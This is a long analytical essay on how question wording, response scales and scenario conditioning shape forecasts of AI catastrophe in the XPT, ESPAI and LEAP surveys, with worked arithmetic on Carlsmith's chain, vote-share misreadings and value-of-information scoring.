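Part of the difficulty is statistical. *What are we weighting for?* (2020) shows that when people estimate probabilities from a record of past events, the absolute error shrinks as the events get rarer but the relative error grows. In 10,000 observations, an event with a 1% chance turns up about 100 times, give or take 10, so the estimate is accurate to within about a tenth of the true figure. An event with a 0.01% chance turns up about once, give or take one, so the estimate could easily be zero or double the true figure. A cautious person who knows this will raise their estimates for rare events. This might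 help explain high answers in percentages, but not why the same people gave such low answers on the second form. For human extinction, there is also no record to count.

Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, writes that people usually treat very unlikely events as if they had no chance of happening, but give them too much weight once somebody asks about them. Examples of other rare events might lower these estimates, perhaps too far.

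### Whether experts would move as far

An employee of the Institute, speaking personally, guessed in the comments on the announcement that the format affected the tournament's participants less than it affected the public, because most of the experts had already formed views on these risks and superforecasters work with probabilities all the time.

Both reasons are plausible, but neither is enough to work out how much less. The reader who had blamed the scale replied that a drop of three orders of magnitude for superforecasters and four for experts would fit the employee's guess and still transform the results. It would also nearly erase the disagreement between the two groups. The XPT medians for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 were 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts. Divided by 1,000 and 10,000 respectively, they become 0.00038% and 0.0003%.

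Giving both forms to experts and superforecasters would provide direct evidence, but Karger said in September 2024 that the Institute had not yet done so. He thought the public result should make readers of the XPT cautious, because the people whose answers fell sharply had started with figures close to those of the experts and superforecasters.

Superforecasters already use very small numbers on a percentage scale, but the format could still affect their answers. Their median for AI extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%, or 1 in a million. The public's median for the same date was also tiny, at 0.001%, yet its estimate for 2100 fell by a factor of 600,000 when the format changed. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* (Grilo, 2024) reports that 7 of 163 forecasters in the tournament gave AI extinction by 2100 a probability of exactly 0, and 10 of 161 did so for nuclear war. They may have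 considered these outcomes impossible or may just have been rounding, but a "1 in X" form would have required them to choose a number.

Specialists in other fields do react to the response scale. Before van der Gaag and colleagues developed their scale with words and numbers, they asked cancer specialists to judge probabilities about their own patients' disease on a plain line marked only 0, 0.5 and 1. The doctors were uncomfortable with how little guidance the line gave them, and when they had to mark several probabilities on the same line, they seemed to space the marks to look neat. The researchers did not measure how much this distorted the answers, and most of the probabilities were far above one in a million.

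Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, acknowledge limits on how well even skilled forecasters can predict rare or unprecedented events. Experts' estimates would probably shift less than the public's, but until somebody tests this, the shift could be a factor of two or a factor of a thousand.

### Other ways to ask about small risks

Researchers can compare formats on risks whose true size they know. Karger tried this during the interview by asking Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is around 1 in 50,000, so her first guess was at least 20 times too low, and her guess after hearing one example was nearly right.

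The example raised her estimate here, so example risks do not always lower answers. It worked because she had reason to think that stings kill more people than lightning does. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how an AI catastrophe ranks against lightning. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes a related argument about reference classes, the groups of similar past events from which forecasters take a starting figure. For car accidents, the choice of past data might change an estimate by 20%. It is much less clear which past cases are similar to a geopolitical event, and the article argues that it is even less clear for AI extinction. Lightning deaths only show what 1 in 300,000 means, but a respondent may mistake them for a reference class for extinction.

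By the time of the interview, Pavel Atanasov was leading a larger experiment for the Institute on low and middling probabilities, with forecasts from a few hundred people so far. Answers were more accurate in some formats than in others, but Karger didn't name the better formats and warned that the pattern might not last. A year earlier, Morris had described related plans to check whether top forecasters contradict themselves about tiny probabilities and how accurate they are in simulated worlds where the researchers know the truth. At that time, the Institute was also testing new ways of asking about tiny probabilities. Morris suggested asking only whether a risk is higher or lower than a comparison value, such as the risk of death by lightning.

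A reader of Morris's post suggested that forecasters first choose a broad range for the risk, such as 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 or 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down. They wouldn't need to know how likely a lightning strike is, but the ranges listed on the form could also anchor their answers.

A logarithmic scale, on which each step is a tenfold change, takes this idea further. *The Improbability Scale* gives an event with probability p a score of −log₁₀(p). Rolling a seven with two dice scores 0.8, and winning the Powerball jackpot scores 8.1. The public's two medians for extinction score 1.3 and 7.2. A percentage line fits all probabilities below 1 in 100 into one hundredth of its length, whereas this scale puts 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1 million three steps apart.

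### One small number in a chain

In a chain, the format matters most for the links that a forecaster finds very unlikely, and these tend to come late. Take Carlsmith's numbers but replace his 40% for disempowerment with 1%:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.01 × 0.95 ≈ 0.13%, or about 1 in 780.

With 0.01% for that link, the product is about 1 in 78,000. A forecaster who means "very unlikely" might write 1% or 0.01%, depending on the form, and this changes the whole estimate a hundredfold. Changes at the likely end of the scale can't offset this, since raising the 80% for incentives to 100% increases the product by only a quarter.

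Chains also offer some protection, because they can spare people from having to name tiny numbers. A forecaster who thinks an outcome has a 1 in 10,000 chance may be unable to distinguish that from 1 in a million when asked directly, but can reach it through four links at 10% each. Errors still compound. If each link should be 10% and the forecaster says 15%, the product is five times too high, which is a serious error but much smaller than a factor of 750,000.

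Likely links need a different form from unlikely ones. With whole numbers, "1 in X" cannot express any probability between 1 in 2 and certainty, which rules out Carlsmith's 65% and 80%. An interviewer can still use it for a likely link by asking for the chance that the link fails, which is 1 in 5 for Carlsmith's incentives premise. For a late link, the interviewer can ask for both a percentage and a "1 in X" figure and show the forecaster the two together. A forecaster who has given 1% and 1 in 50,000 for the same claim then has to decide which, if either, they believe.

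## How the wording of the event and the date moves the answer

How a question describes an event and asks for its date can also change the forecast, even among experts. The best evidence comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which randomly assigns AI researchers to different wordings of a question. Random assignment makes it very unlikely that a large difference between the groups' answers comes from differences between the people in them.

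AI Impacts, a research organisation, ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts had not yet published the 2024 results as of October 2025, so the detailed comparisons come from the surveys up to 2023.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. Invitations went to about 18,500 working email addresses, and 2,778 people (15%) responded. The team offered $50 for roughly 16 minutes' work, and the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. Women and people working in industry still took part less often than others. That could bias the overall results, but it cannot explain a difference between two wordings, because the team randomly assigned the wordings among the people who responded.

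### From three answers to a curve

Each researcher who answered a question about timing gave three pairs of numbers, each with a number of years and a probability. Someone might give a milestone a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers. This is a rising curve F(t), the probability of reaching the milestone within t years, and two numbers determine its form, a shape k and a scale θ. The fitting procedure looks for the k and θ that make the total squared error as small as possible:

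[p₁ − F(t₁)]² + [p₂ − F(t₂)]² + [p₃ − F(t₃)]²

In the example, a curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 16.9 comes close, with 10% at 5 years, 50% at 20 and 88% at 50. It also gives probabilities for dates the researcher never mentioned, such as 69% within 30 years.

The last step is to average everyone's curves year by year. If half of the curves give 80% by 2047 and the other half give 20%, the average is 50%. A headline such as "50% by 2047" means the average curve reaches 50% in 2047, and few respondents may have named that date.

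A gamma curve can't always fit a respondent's three answers exactly. In one example from Adamczewski (2024), *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve implied 99.98%. When Adamczewski used more flexible curves that match all three answers exactly, the average barely changed.

Averaging the years directly would have been much worse, because some respondents wrote "never", which Grace and colleagues converted to 100 million years. The mean answer for the number of years until the automation of all occupations becomes 50% likely was about 784,000, and the median was 70.

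### Asking for a probability or for a year

Half of the respondents received a set of years and gave a probability for each, while the other half received the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90% and gave a year for each. Either way, the answers are points on a curve showing the probability that the event happens by a given year, so a person with settled beliefs would describe the same curve in both formats.

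The survey's main milestone is high-level machine intelligence, which is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents who gave probabilities put the 50% point 34 years from 2023, in 2057, and those who gave years put it 17 years away, in 2040. The published date of 2047 combines the two formats with equal weight. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) write in the paper's preprint that they do not know which format is more accurate.

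The gap also appears for milestones that seemed much closer. Researchers asked for the probability that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043 gave a median of 50%. Among those who gave years instead, about 85% said the probability would reach 50% by 2043 or earlier.

One possible reason is that asking when the probability will reach 90% implies that it will. Doubters have to write "never" or a huge number, whereas they can write 5% when asked about a fixed year. This might lead people to name earlier years, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since presumably few people doubted that machines would eventually be able to do a salesperson's job.

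The same pattern appeared in 2016 and 2022, so changes between surveys are easier to trust than the dates themselves. In 2022, the 50% point for high-level machine intelligence was 37 years away when the two formats were combined. A year later, it was 34 years away even in the format that produces later dates. Among respondents who supplied years, the shift between the two surveys was too large to plausibly be due to sampling chance (p = 0.0001). The 2023 survey covered four additional venues, but respondents from the two original venues had very similar views to the full sample.

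### Every task or every occupation

Some respondents answered a different question about the same kind of achievement. It asked when "full automation of labor" would be feasible, meaning that for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. These are the years by which each survey's average curve reached 50%:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
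|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

If anything, the dates should be in the opposite order. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task could presumably also do every occupation. Full automation of labour might even come first, since some tasks belong to no occupation.

This gap appears in the raw answers, so the curve fitting did not create it. When respondents were asked about the next 20 years, the median probability was 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations.

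Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they list several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Respondents who expected a war or a collapse would therefore give later dates for occupations. A rough calculation suggests that this cannot explain much. If the clause were the only difference between the questions, then:

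P(milestone) ≥ P(no disruption) × P(milestone | no disruption).

With the median answers, 2% ≥ P(no disruption) × 30%, so science would have at most a 7% chance of getting through 20 years without major disruption. The mean answers, 12% and 35%, raise that limit only to about 35%. It's hard to believe that typical AI researchers were this pessimistic, or that their pessimism wouldn't have shown in their other answers.

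The questions asked just before may better explain the difference. Respondents in the occupations group first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable, and estimated when that would happen. Jobs in computing and mathematics were the most common choice, followed by jobs in the sciences. Full automation cannot come before the last occupation can be automated, so a person who has just written "80 years" for one job can hardly write "30 years" for all of them. The tasks group did not have to think of the hardest task.

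If this is the main cause, the later date may reflect more careful thought, and 2047 may be earlier than these researchers would say on reflection. But dwelling on the hardest job could also make people too pessimistic. Giving half of the tasks group the same job questions first would show how much the order matters.

A third possibility is that respondents dated the adoption of the machines instead of their feasibility. Both definitions excluded adoption, but "full automation of labor" sounds like an economy in which nobody works. Someone who pictures that will allow time for building robots, changing laws and persuading patients to accept robot surgeons. Grace and colleagues also suspect, from testing the questions, that people thought of physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks. Either misreading could add decades to a forecast without being detectable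 from the answers.

People who cite a date from the survey mostly use the earlier one. Adamczewski looked at 20 works that cited the preprint and found that six gave only the date for tasks, one gave both dates, and the rest gave neither. In their 2026 review, Sarma and colleagues also give 2047 as the survey's key finding on timelines, though they list framing effects among the limitations of expert surveys.

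Adamczewski therefore recommends a single estimate that gives the two questions equal weight. His combined curve, which uses the median instead of the mean across respondents, reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. A single estimate stops readers from choosing whichever date suits them. However, if respondents had a different event in mind for each question, 2073 is not a forecast of either event.

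### Three questions about extinction

The survey also asked for the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent saw one of three versions. These are the results from 2023:

| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
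| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Losing control of advanced AI is one way AI advances could cause such a catastrophe. Terrorists might also use AI to design a virus, or governments might use it to fight a war that nobody survives. The question about AI advances covers all of these, so its probability should be at least as high as the one for loss of control, but the median answer was higher for loss of control.

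The doubling of the median from 5% to 10% makes the effect look larger than it was. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from one to the next when a few answers change. The share answering 10% or more rose by only about four percentage points, but that was enough to bring it above half. The means differ by 3.2 points, about 2.7 times the standard error, so the difference is probably real but modest. The 2022 survey found the same medians with much smaller groups.

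Naming a specific danger may bring it to mind and make it seem more likely, as Tversky and Koehler's support theory predicts. Some respondents may also have misread the question as conditional and estimated how likely extinction would be if people could not control AI. That conditional probability can be higher than the probability of extinction from all AI advances without contradiction, because it leaves out the chance that people stay in control.

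These results don't show that any particular researcher was incoherent, since one person's 5% for AI advances doesn't contradict another person's 10% for loss of control. But if every respondent would have given the broader event at least as high a probability as the narrower one, two random groups should have shown the same order, apart from sampling error. The reversal is therefore evidence that some people's answers depend on which question they see. It doesn't show who those people are or whether they would have corrected themselves after seeing both questions together. In the Linda test, by contrast, the same students judged both statements.

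Adding the 100-year limit lowered the mean answer by 1.8 points, as expected, but a difference this small could be due to chance. Perhaps most respondents think that if AI is going to cause such a catastrophe, it will do so within a century. They may also have paid little attention to the date. If so, people would give nearly the same probabilities for a chain with a deadline of 2070 as for one with a deadline of 2120.

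AI Impacts concludes from these results only that the typical respondent puts the risk at 5% or more, since the median for all time should be at least as high as the 5% median for the next 100 years. This is a reasonable summary of what researchers report, but some have doubted that it reflects what the field believes. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, several objected to how the questions were framed and to AI Impacts' funding from groups that promote effective altruism, a movement much concerned with AI risk.

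The median was also 5% among respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so the result does not seem to come from people who already worried about AI. The framing could still have influenced it, since people without settled views may be the most easily swayed by a question that mentions extinction.

AI Impacts also doubts that its respondents would give far smaller numbers in the "1 in X" format that lowered the public's estimates so much. It notes that the researchers who had thought most about AI's impacts gave probabilities similar to or somewhat higher than those of other respondents. This is only partly reassuring, because they may have thought about the subject because they were already worried.

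The wording also combines extinction and permanent disempowerment, which a chain might separate. Some respondents mentioned dangers other than extinction in their written comments, and AI Impacts acknowledges that the answers don't show how much of the 5% is for literal extinction. Permanent disempowerment would satisfy Carlsmith's fifth premise, and his sixth is the separate claim that such disempowerment is a catastrophe.

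### Whether other surveys agree

ESPAI has found both timing effects three times, but always with nearly the same questionnaire. Comparisons with other surveys are less clear because the respondents and the year differ along with the wording.

In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports medians of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. These dates are close to ESPAI's date for tasks, even though the question is about occupations. That fits the idea that physical work explains much of the gap between tasks and occupations. But the panel answered after more than two years of rapid progress, and it gave dates assuming the milestone arrives this century. That assumption removes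 the "never" answers and the very distant dates that push ESPAI's average curve so far into the future.

Answers can differ even when the wording stays the same. All three published ESPAI surveys asked how good or bad the long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence would be, and the median probability for "extremely bad" outcomes was 5% each time. In 2019, a separate team asked researchers from two of the same conferences about the same five outcome categories, and Grace and colleagues report that the median for "extremely bad" was 2%.

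### The first link of a chain

A forecaster who wants an expert figure for the arrival of powerful AI could take it from any of ESPAI's timing questions. Carlsmith's remaining five links multiply to about 7.9%, so it is easy to see how much the choice matters. The table uses the median answers for 2073, 50 years after the survey and close to his deadline of 2070:

| Source of the first link | Probability by 2073 | Chain product |
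|---|---|---|
| Every task, respondents supplied years | 90% | 7.1% |
| Every task, respondents supplied probabilities | at least 50% | at least 4.0% |
| Every occupation, respondents supplied years | between 10% and 50% | 0.8% to 4.0% |
| Every occupation, respondents supplied probabilities | 10% | 0.8% |

Two entries are only bounds because the survey did not ask those groups about exactly this point on the curve. For tasks, it asked for probabilities up to 40 years ahead instead of 50, a mistake from the first survey that the team kept to keep the results comparable.

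The product varies ninefold, although all the answers come from the same population of researchers in the same month. The range is wider for a nearer deadline, 2043, where the median was 50% among respondents who gave years for tasks and 2% among those who gave probabilities for occupations, a factor of 25.

Neither milestone is a good substitute for Carlsmith's first premise. An APS system only has to outperform the best humans at some powerful kinds of work, so it should arrive no later than machines that can do everything. Yet the median for tasks in the top row is 90%, well above Carlsmith's 65% for the easier event. A forecaster who adopts ESPAI's harder milestone would also have to re-estimate the later links, because machines that can do every job would be in a much stronger position to take power than the weakest systems Carlsmith had in mind.

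## Questions conditional on a scenario or an early indicator

ESPAI's dates for powerful AI depend on how the question is worded, so any chain that starts from one of them is uncertain because it is unclear which wording to trust. A researcher can avoid this problem by describing a level of AI progress in detail and asking how likely a catastrophe is if the world reaches it. A researcher can also pick an event that might happen within a few years, such as an AI system hacking its way to more resources, and ask how much it would change a forecaster's view of the final outcome. In both cases the forecaster gives one conditional probability, whereas Carlsmith's reviewers gave six. Forecasters still have to judge whether the systems would be misaligned and whether people would stop them, but they don't give separate probabilities for those judgments.

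### LEAP's three scenarios for 2030

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to run it for three years. More than 300 computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists answer a new set of questions about once a month, as do 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Several of the questions rely on three scenarios for what AI will be able to do at the end of 2030. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used the same scenarios in a separate survey and summarise them roughly as follows:

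| Scenario | Freelance software work | Research | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI can do half of the jobs that take an experienced person a day | Writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | Can unload the dishwasher in some homes |
| Moderate | AI can do almost all jobs that take five days | Automated labs make rapid advances in, for example, solar cells | Do the dishes as fast as people |
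| Rapid | AI surpasses all freelance engineers | Work that took years takes months or days | Can help in any home or factory |

A capability counts if some AI system can match a human professional's reliability, at least roughly, at no greater cost. The system does not have to be in use, so a ban on robot taxis would not change a rapid scenario into a slow one. Progress may be uneven, so respondents pick the scenario that matches best overall.

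None of LEAP's three scenarios describes a standstill. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes OECD scenarios for 2030, and in one of them capabilities stay largely where they were in 2025. A LEAP panelist who expects that has to choose "slow". In November 2025 one critic objected that even the slow scenario assumed a great deal of progress, and that presenting it as the minimum could push answers upwards. The critic put the chance of reaching the slow scenario by the end of 2030 well below 1 in 1,000. One of the LEAP report's authors replied that "best match" also covers slower worlds, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already arrived. A year of fast progress has weakened the critic's objection. But if respondents disagree this much about what AI can do today, they may also picture different worlds when they read the same description of 2030.

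### Catastrophe after slow and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers LEAP's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Panelists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. These are the experts' medians:

| AI catastrophe by | If progress to 2030 is slow | If progress to 2030 is rapid | Ratio |
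|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The condition covers only the years up to 2030, so the 2% includes worlds where progress starts slowly but speeds up later and powerful AI arrives in, say, 2045. Panelists with high and low estimates agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

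The effect is similar in size to an earlier XPT result, in which superforecasters more than quadrupled their probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 when they assumed that AGI or similarly powerful AI would exist.

Panelists also estimated the risk of an equally large catastrophe from any cause. Assuming rapid progress, the experts' median was 15% by 2100, compared with 10% for AI alone. The Institute divided each person's estimate for AI by their estimate for all causes, and the median share was 67% under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress. Experts who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming so entangled with other dangers that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it.

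These forecasts don't show that slowing AI down would cut the risk to a fifth, because a scenario can be evidence about the present as well as a cause of later outcomes. The panel's forecasts of cybercrime show this. Experts expected Americans to report $25 billion of losses to the FBI in 2026 if progress to 2030 is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. AI in 2030 cannot affect losses in 2026, so panelists must have treated the scenario as a clue to how fast AI was already advancing. For 2031, the figures were $46 billion and $70 billion.

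The 10% is not comparable with the product of Carlsmith's six probabilities either, because the two cover different outcomes. A permanent loss of human control with few deaths would satisfy all six of his premises but would not count toward the 10%. The 10% does include a disaster that killed a billion people and left the survivors in charge, which would not satisfy all his premises.

Other questions in the wave had no scenario attached. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave even odds that the event, if it happens, would come by 2035. Multiplying the medians gives about a 31% chance by 2035 for experts and 35% for superforecasters. Both groups think a serious AI accident is more likely than not by the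 end of 2050, but that a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity is unlikely even after rapid progress. Good Judgment's superforecasters similarly doubted that a trillion-dollar failure would end in disempowerment.

Precise wording also has a drawback, as Carlsmith warned. The median panelist gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This did not count as restricting an initial release, because Anthropic had already released the models.

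### Growth and jobs under the same scenarios

It is hard to check whether people's conditional forecasts of long-run catastrophes are consistent with their overall forecasts. The check is easier for economic forecasts because respondents to one survey gave both kinds. Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Each person forecast the US economy first with no scenario assumed and then under each of the three scenarios.

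The median economist expected annual growth over the five years to 2030 to average 2.0% after slow progress, 2.6% after moderate progress and 3.3% after rapid progress. On average, economists gave the scenarios probabilities of 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0%. By the law of total probability, the overall forecast should be close to:

0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.6% + 0.140 × 3.3% = 2.47%.

Their median forecast with no scenario assumed was 2.5%. The agreement is only approximate evidence of coherence, since it combines averages and medians from different questions, but it shows that the economists' modest overall forecast does not conflict with their larger forecast for rapid progress. They thought rapid progress was unlikely, so it has little effect on the overall figure.

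Individual answers were less consistent. A person's overall forecast has to lie between their lowest and highest scenario forecasts, since the scenarios are meant to cover every possibility. The researchers asked the economists, AI experts and superforecasters to review answers that broke this rule or seemed odd in other ways, then dropped any that still broke it. The main comparison for growth kept 64 of the 69 economists but only 261 of the 401 members of the public. The public had no chance to revise, which explains some of the difference, but many people apparently cannot keep even three conditional forecasts consistent with an overall one.

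Economists forecast that 55.0% of American adults would be working or looking for work in 2050 if AI progress is rapid and 59.2% if it is slow, down from 62% in early 2026. Karger and colleagues attribute the gap of 4.2 percentage points, roughly 10 million jobs, to AI. They add that the rapid and slow scenarios probably differ in other ways too, so the gap is not a clean estimate of AI's effect.

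The same data show how much of the uncertainty a scenario removes. If X is growth and S is the scenario, the total variance of X splits into two parts:

Var(X) = E[Var(X | S)] + Var(E[X | S]).

In economists' forecasts of growth up to 2030, 94.9% of the variance was uncertainty that remains, on average, once the scenario is known. The other 5.1% came from not knowing which scenario will happen. Most of the total variance was each economist's own uncertainty. Disagreement between economists about what happens within a scenario contributed 16.1%, and disagreement about which scenario will happen contributed 0.3%.

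Economists therefore seem to disagree mainly about what powerful AI would do to the economy, not about whether it will exist. Cunningham argued the opposite in 2025. But the calculation assumes that everyone had roughly the same AI in mind for each scenario. If one economist imagines a much more capable "rapid" AI than another, their disagreement about AI will look like a disagreement about economics.

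### A vote share reported as a probability

To combine scenario forecasts into an overall risk, a researcher needs the probability of each scenario. LEAP's first waves instead asked panelists what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. When the Institute announced the results in November 2025, it described the answers as probabilities, writing that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress.

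One critic compared this to an election, where a candidate forecast to win 55% of the vote may have a far higher than 55% chance of winning. The same critic described a person who sees a 51% chance of an unmistakable leap in AI and a 49% chance of no progress at all. That person expects either everyone or nobody on the panel to choose "rapid", and it is unclear whether they should answer 100% or 51%.

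A second critic worked through the arithmetic. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it does not. The expected vote share is:

0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% = 35%.

This is the best answer if the organisers penalise the squared error, as LEAP does. If they penalised the absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the more likely of the two outcomes, so 23% is not the best answer under either rule.

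Working backwards with the same expectations about the panel, a panelist who answers 23% must give rapid progress only about a 5% chance, since (23 − 20) / (85 − 20) = 0.046. If the panelist instead expects the whole panel to recognise whichever scenario arrives, 23% is also their probability of rapid progress. Readers cannot tell these cases apart from the published average. Some panelists probably didn't do this arithmetic at all. The question came with three and a half pages of scenario descriptions, and one superforecaster on the panel admitted having answered as if it were about the probability of rapid progress.

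The LEAP team chose the indirect wording partly because people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, whereas the organisers can count the panel's votes and score each forecast against them. Karger also argued that a stubborn panelist might call progress rapid whatever happened, so their forecast of what other experts will conclude is more useful than their own verdict. The second critic accepted both points but replied that one number cannot separate a panelist's view of AI from their view of the panel. A panelist might answer 50% because they think rapid progress is as likely as not, or because they expect the panel to choose at random.

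The critic proposed first asking panelists for their own probability of each scenario, then adding questions about the panel that the organisers can score. This would lengthen the survey but provide the figure most readers thought they were getting.

By early December 2025 the Institute had corrected its report and announcement to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". Karger maintained that the mistake had no large effect on the report's main findings, each of which other evidence also supported. The second critic agreed that the mistake did not invalidate the rest of the report.

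The survey of economists, which began before the dispute, used a better question. Respondents gave the probability that a future expert panel would choose each scenario most often. Their answers are real probabilities, though of the panel's verdict rather than of the scenario itself. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a short summary of that survey, describes the 47% for moderate progress as the chance that this scenario would most closely match the world in 2030. That is accurate only if respondents expected the panel to judge correctly. Someone who gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks the panel has a 10% chance of misjudging whether it happened, should answer 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 10%, or about 28%.

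### From two scenarios to one overall risk

Suppose someone ignores the problem and uses the vote shares as probabilities. Slow progress gets 28%, rapid progress gets 23%, and the remaining 49% goes to moderate progress. If m is the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 after moderate progress, the overall risk is:

0.28 × 2% + 0.49 × m + 0.23 × 10% = 2.9% + 0.49 × m.

The risk after moderate progress presumably lies between 2% and 10%, so the overall risk is between 3.8% and 7.8%.

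| Source of the scenario weights | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP vote shares, read as probabilities | 28% | 49% | 23% | 3.8% to 7.8% |
| The same, with rapid progress cut to 5% | 28% | 67% | 5% | 2.4% to 7.8% |
| Economists' probabilities | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% | 3.1% to 6.9% |

Misreading the vote shares could raise the lower end of the range by more than half, but a forecast for the moderate case would narrow the range far more than better weights would. All three rows also combine weights from 2025 and early 2026 with risk forecasts from May and June 2026, when panelists had seen newer AI systems. The simplest remedy is to ask the same people, in the same survey wave, for the three probabilities, the three conditional risks and the overall risk, and check that the answers are consistent.

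### How conditional trees find early indicators

Nobody can soon check a scenario forecast for 2100, and even the scenarios for 2030 leave room for argument. An early indicator is a narrower event with an earlier date and a clear test of whether it happened. Choosing an indicator that matters is difficult. Forecasting websites have hundreds of questions about AI, but people often pick them because the event is interesting in itself, and knowing the answer may not help much in predicting catastrophe.

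McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tried to find better questions by interviewing 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee first estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction, defined as a population below 5,000, by 2100. They then named an event, often for 2030, that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would greatly change that estimate. Next they supposed that this event had happened and named another for a later date, and so on. The result is a conditional tree, a simple Bayesian network in which each event changes the probability of the ones after it.

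The researchers turned the interviewees' rough ideas into 75 questions with exact criteria. One interviewee's idea became a question about whether AI systems will take away people's ordinary rights by 2030. The answer counts as yes if, for example, AI systems in some country freeze the assets of at least 1% of the population for more than a year, or prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

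Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute on each question. The researchers used these quick answers, and rankings from colleagues who knew the worried experts' views well, to choose a shorter list. The superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question, estimating the probability of the event and the probability of extinction if it happened.

A tree with several events soon needs as many probabilities as a long chain. For four of the best questions, the researchers asked the superforecasters about all 16 combinations of true and false answers. They thought this would be too much work for the experts, so most of the study's results concern one event at a time.

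### The value of information

McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their mind. Call the final outcome U and the early event C. Suppose a forecaster gives these invented probabilities:

- P(U) = 4%
- P(C) = 20%
- P(U | C) = 10%

The probability of the outcome if the event does not happen follows from the law of total probability:

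P(U | not C) = (P(U) − P(C) × P(U | C)) / (1 − P(C)) = (0.04 − 0.02) / 0.80 = 2.5%.

If the top line were negative, the forecaster's answers would contradict one another. The researchers' survey checked for this and prompted people to revise.

The forecaster has a 20% chance of moving up by 6 percentage points and an 80% chance of moving down by 1.5. These average out to zero, as they must for anyone coherent, because a person who expected to become more worried should already be more worried. A useful measure therefore has to count the size of each move and ignore its direction. McCaslin and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a move from an old probability q to a new probability p, it is:

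D(p, q) = p × log₂(p / q) + (1 − p) × log₂((1 − p) / (1 − q)).

The value of information is the average over the two possible answers:

P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U)).

In the example, D is 0.0484 for the move up to 10% and 0.0049 for the move down to 2.5%. The value of information is 0.20 × 0.0484 + 0.80 × 0.0049 = 0.0136 bits.

That number is hard to interpret alone, so the researchers divided it by its maximum, the information the forecaster would gain from learning for certain whether U happens. For a 4% probability, the maximum is 0.242 bits. The question therefore scores 0.0136 / 0.242, or 5.6%, which is the share of the forecaster's uncertainty it would resolve.

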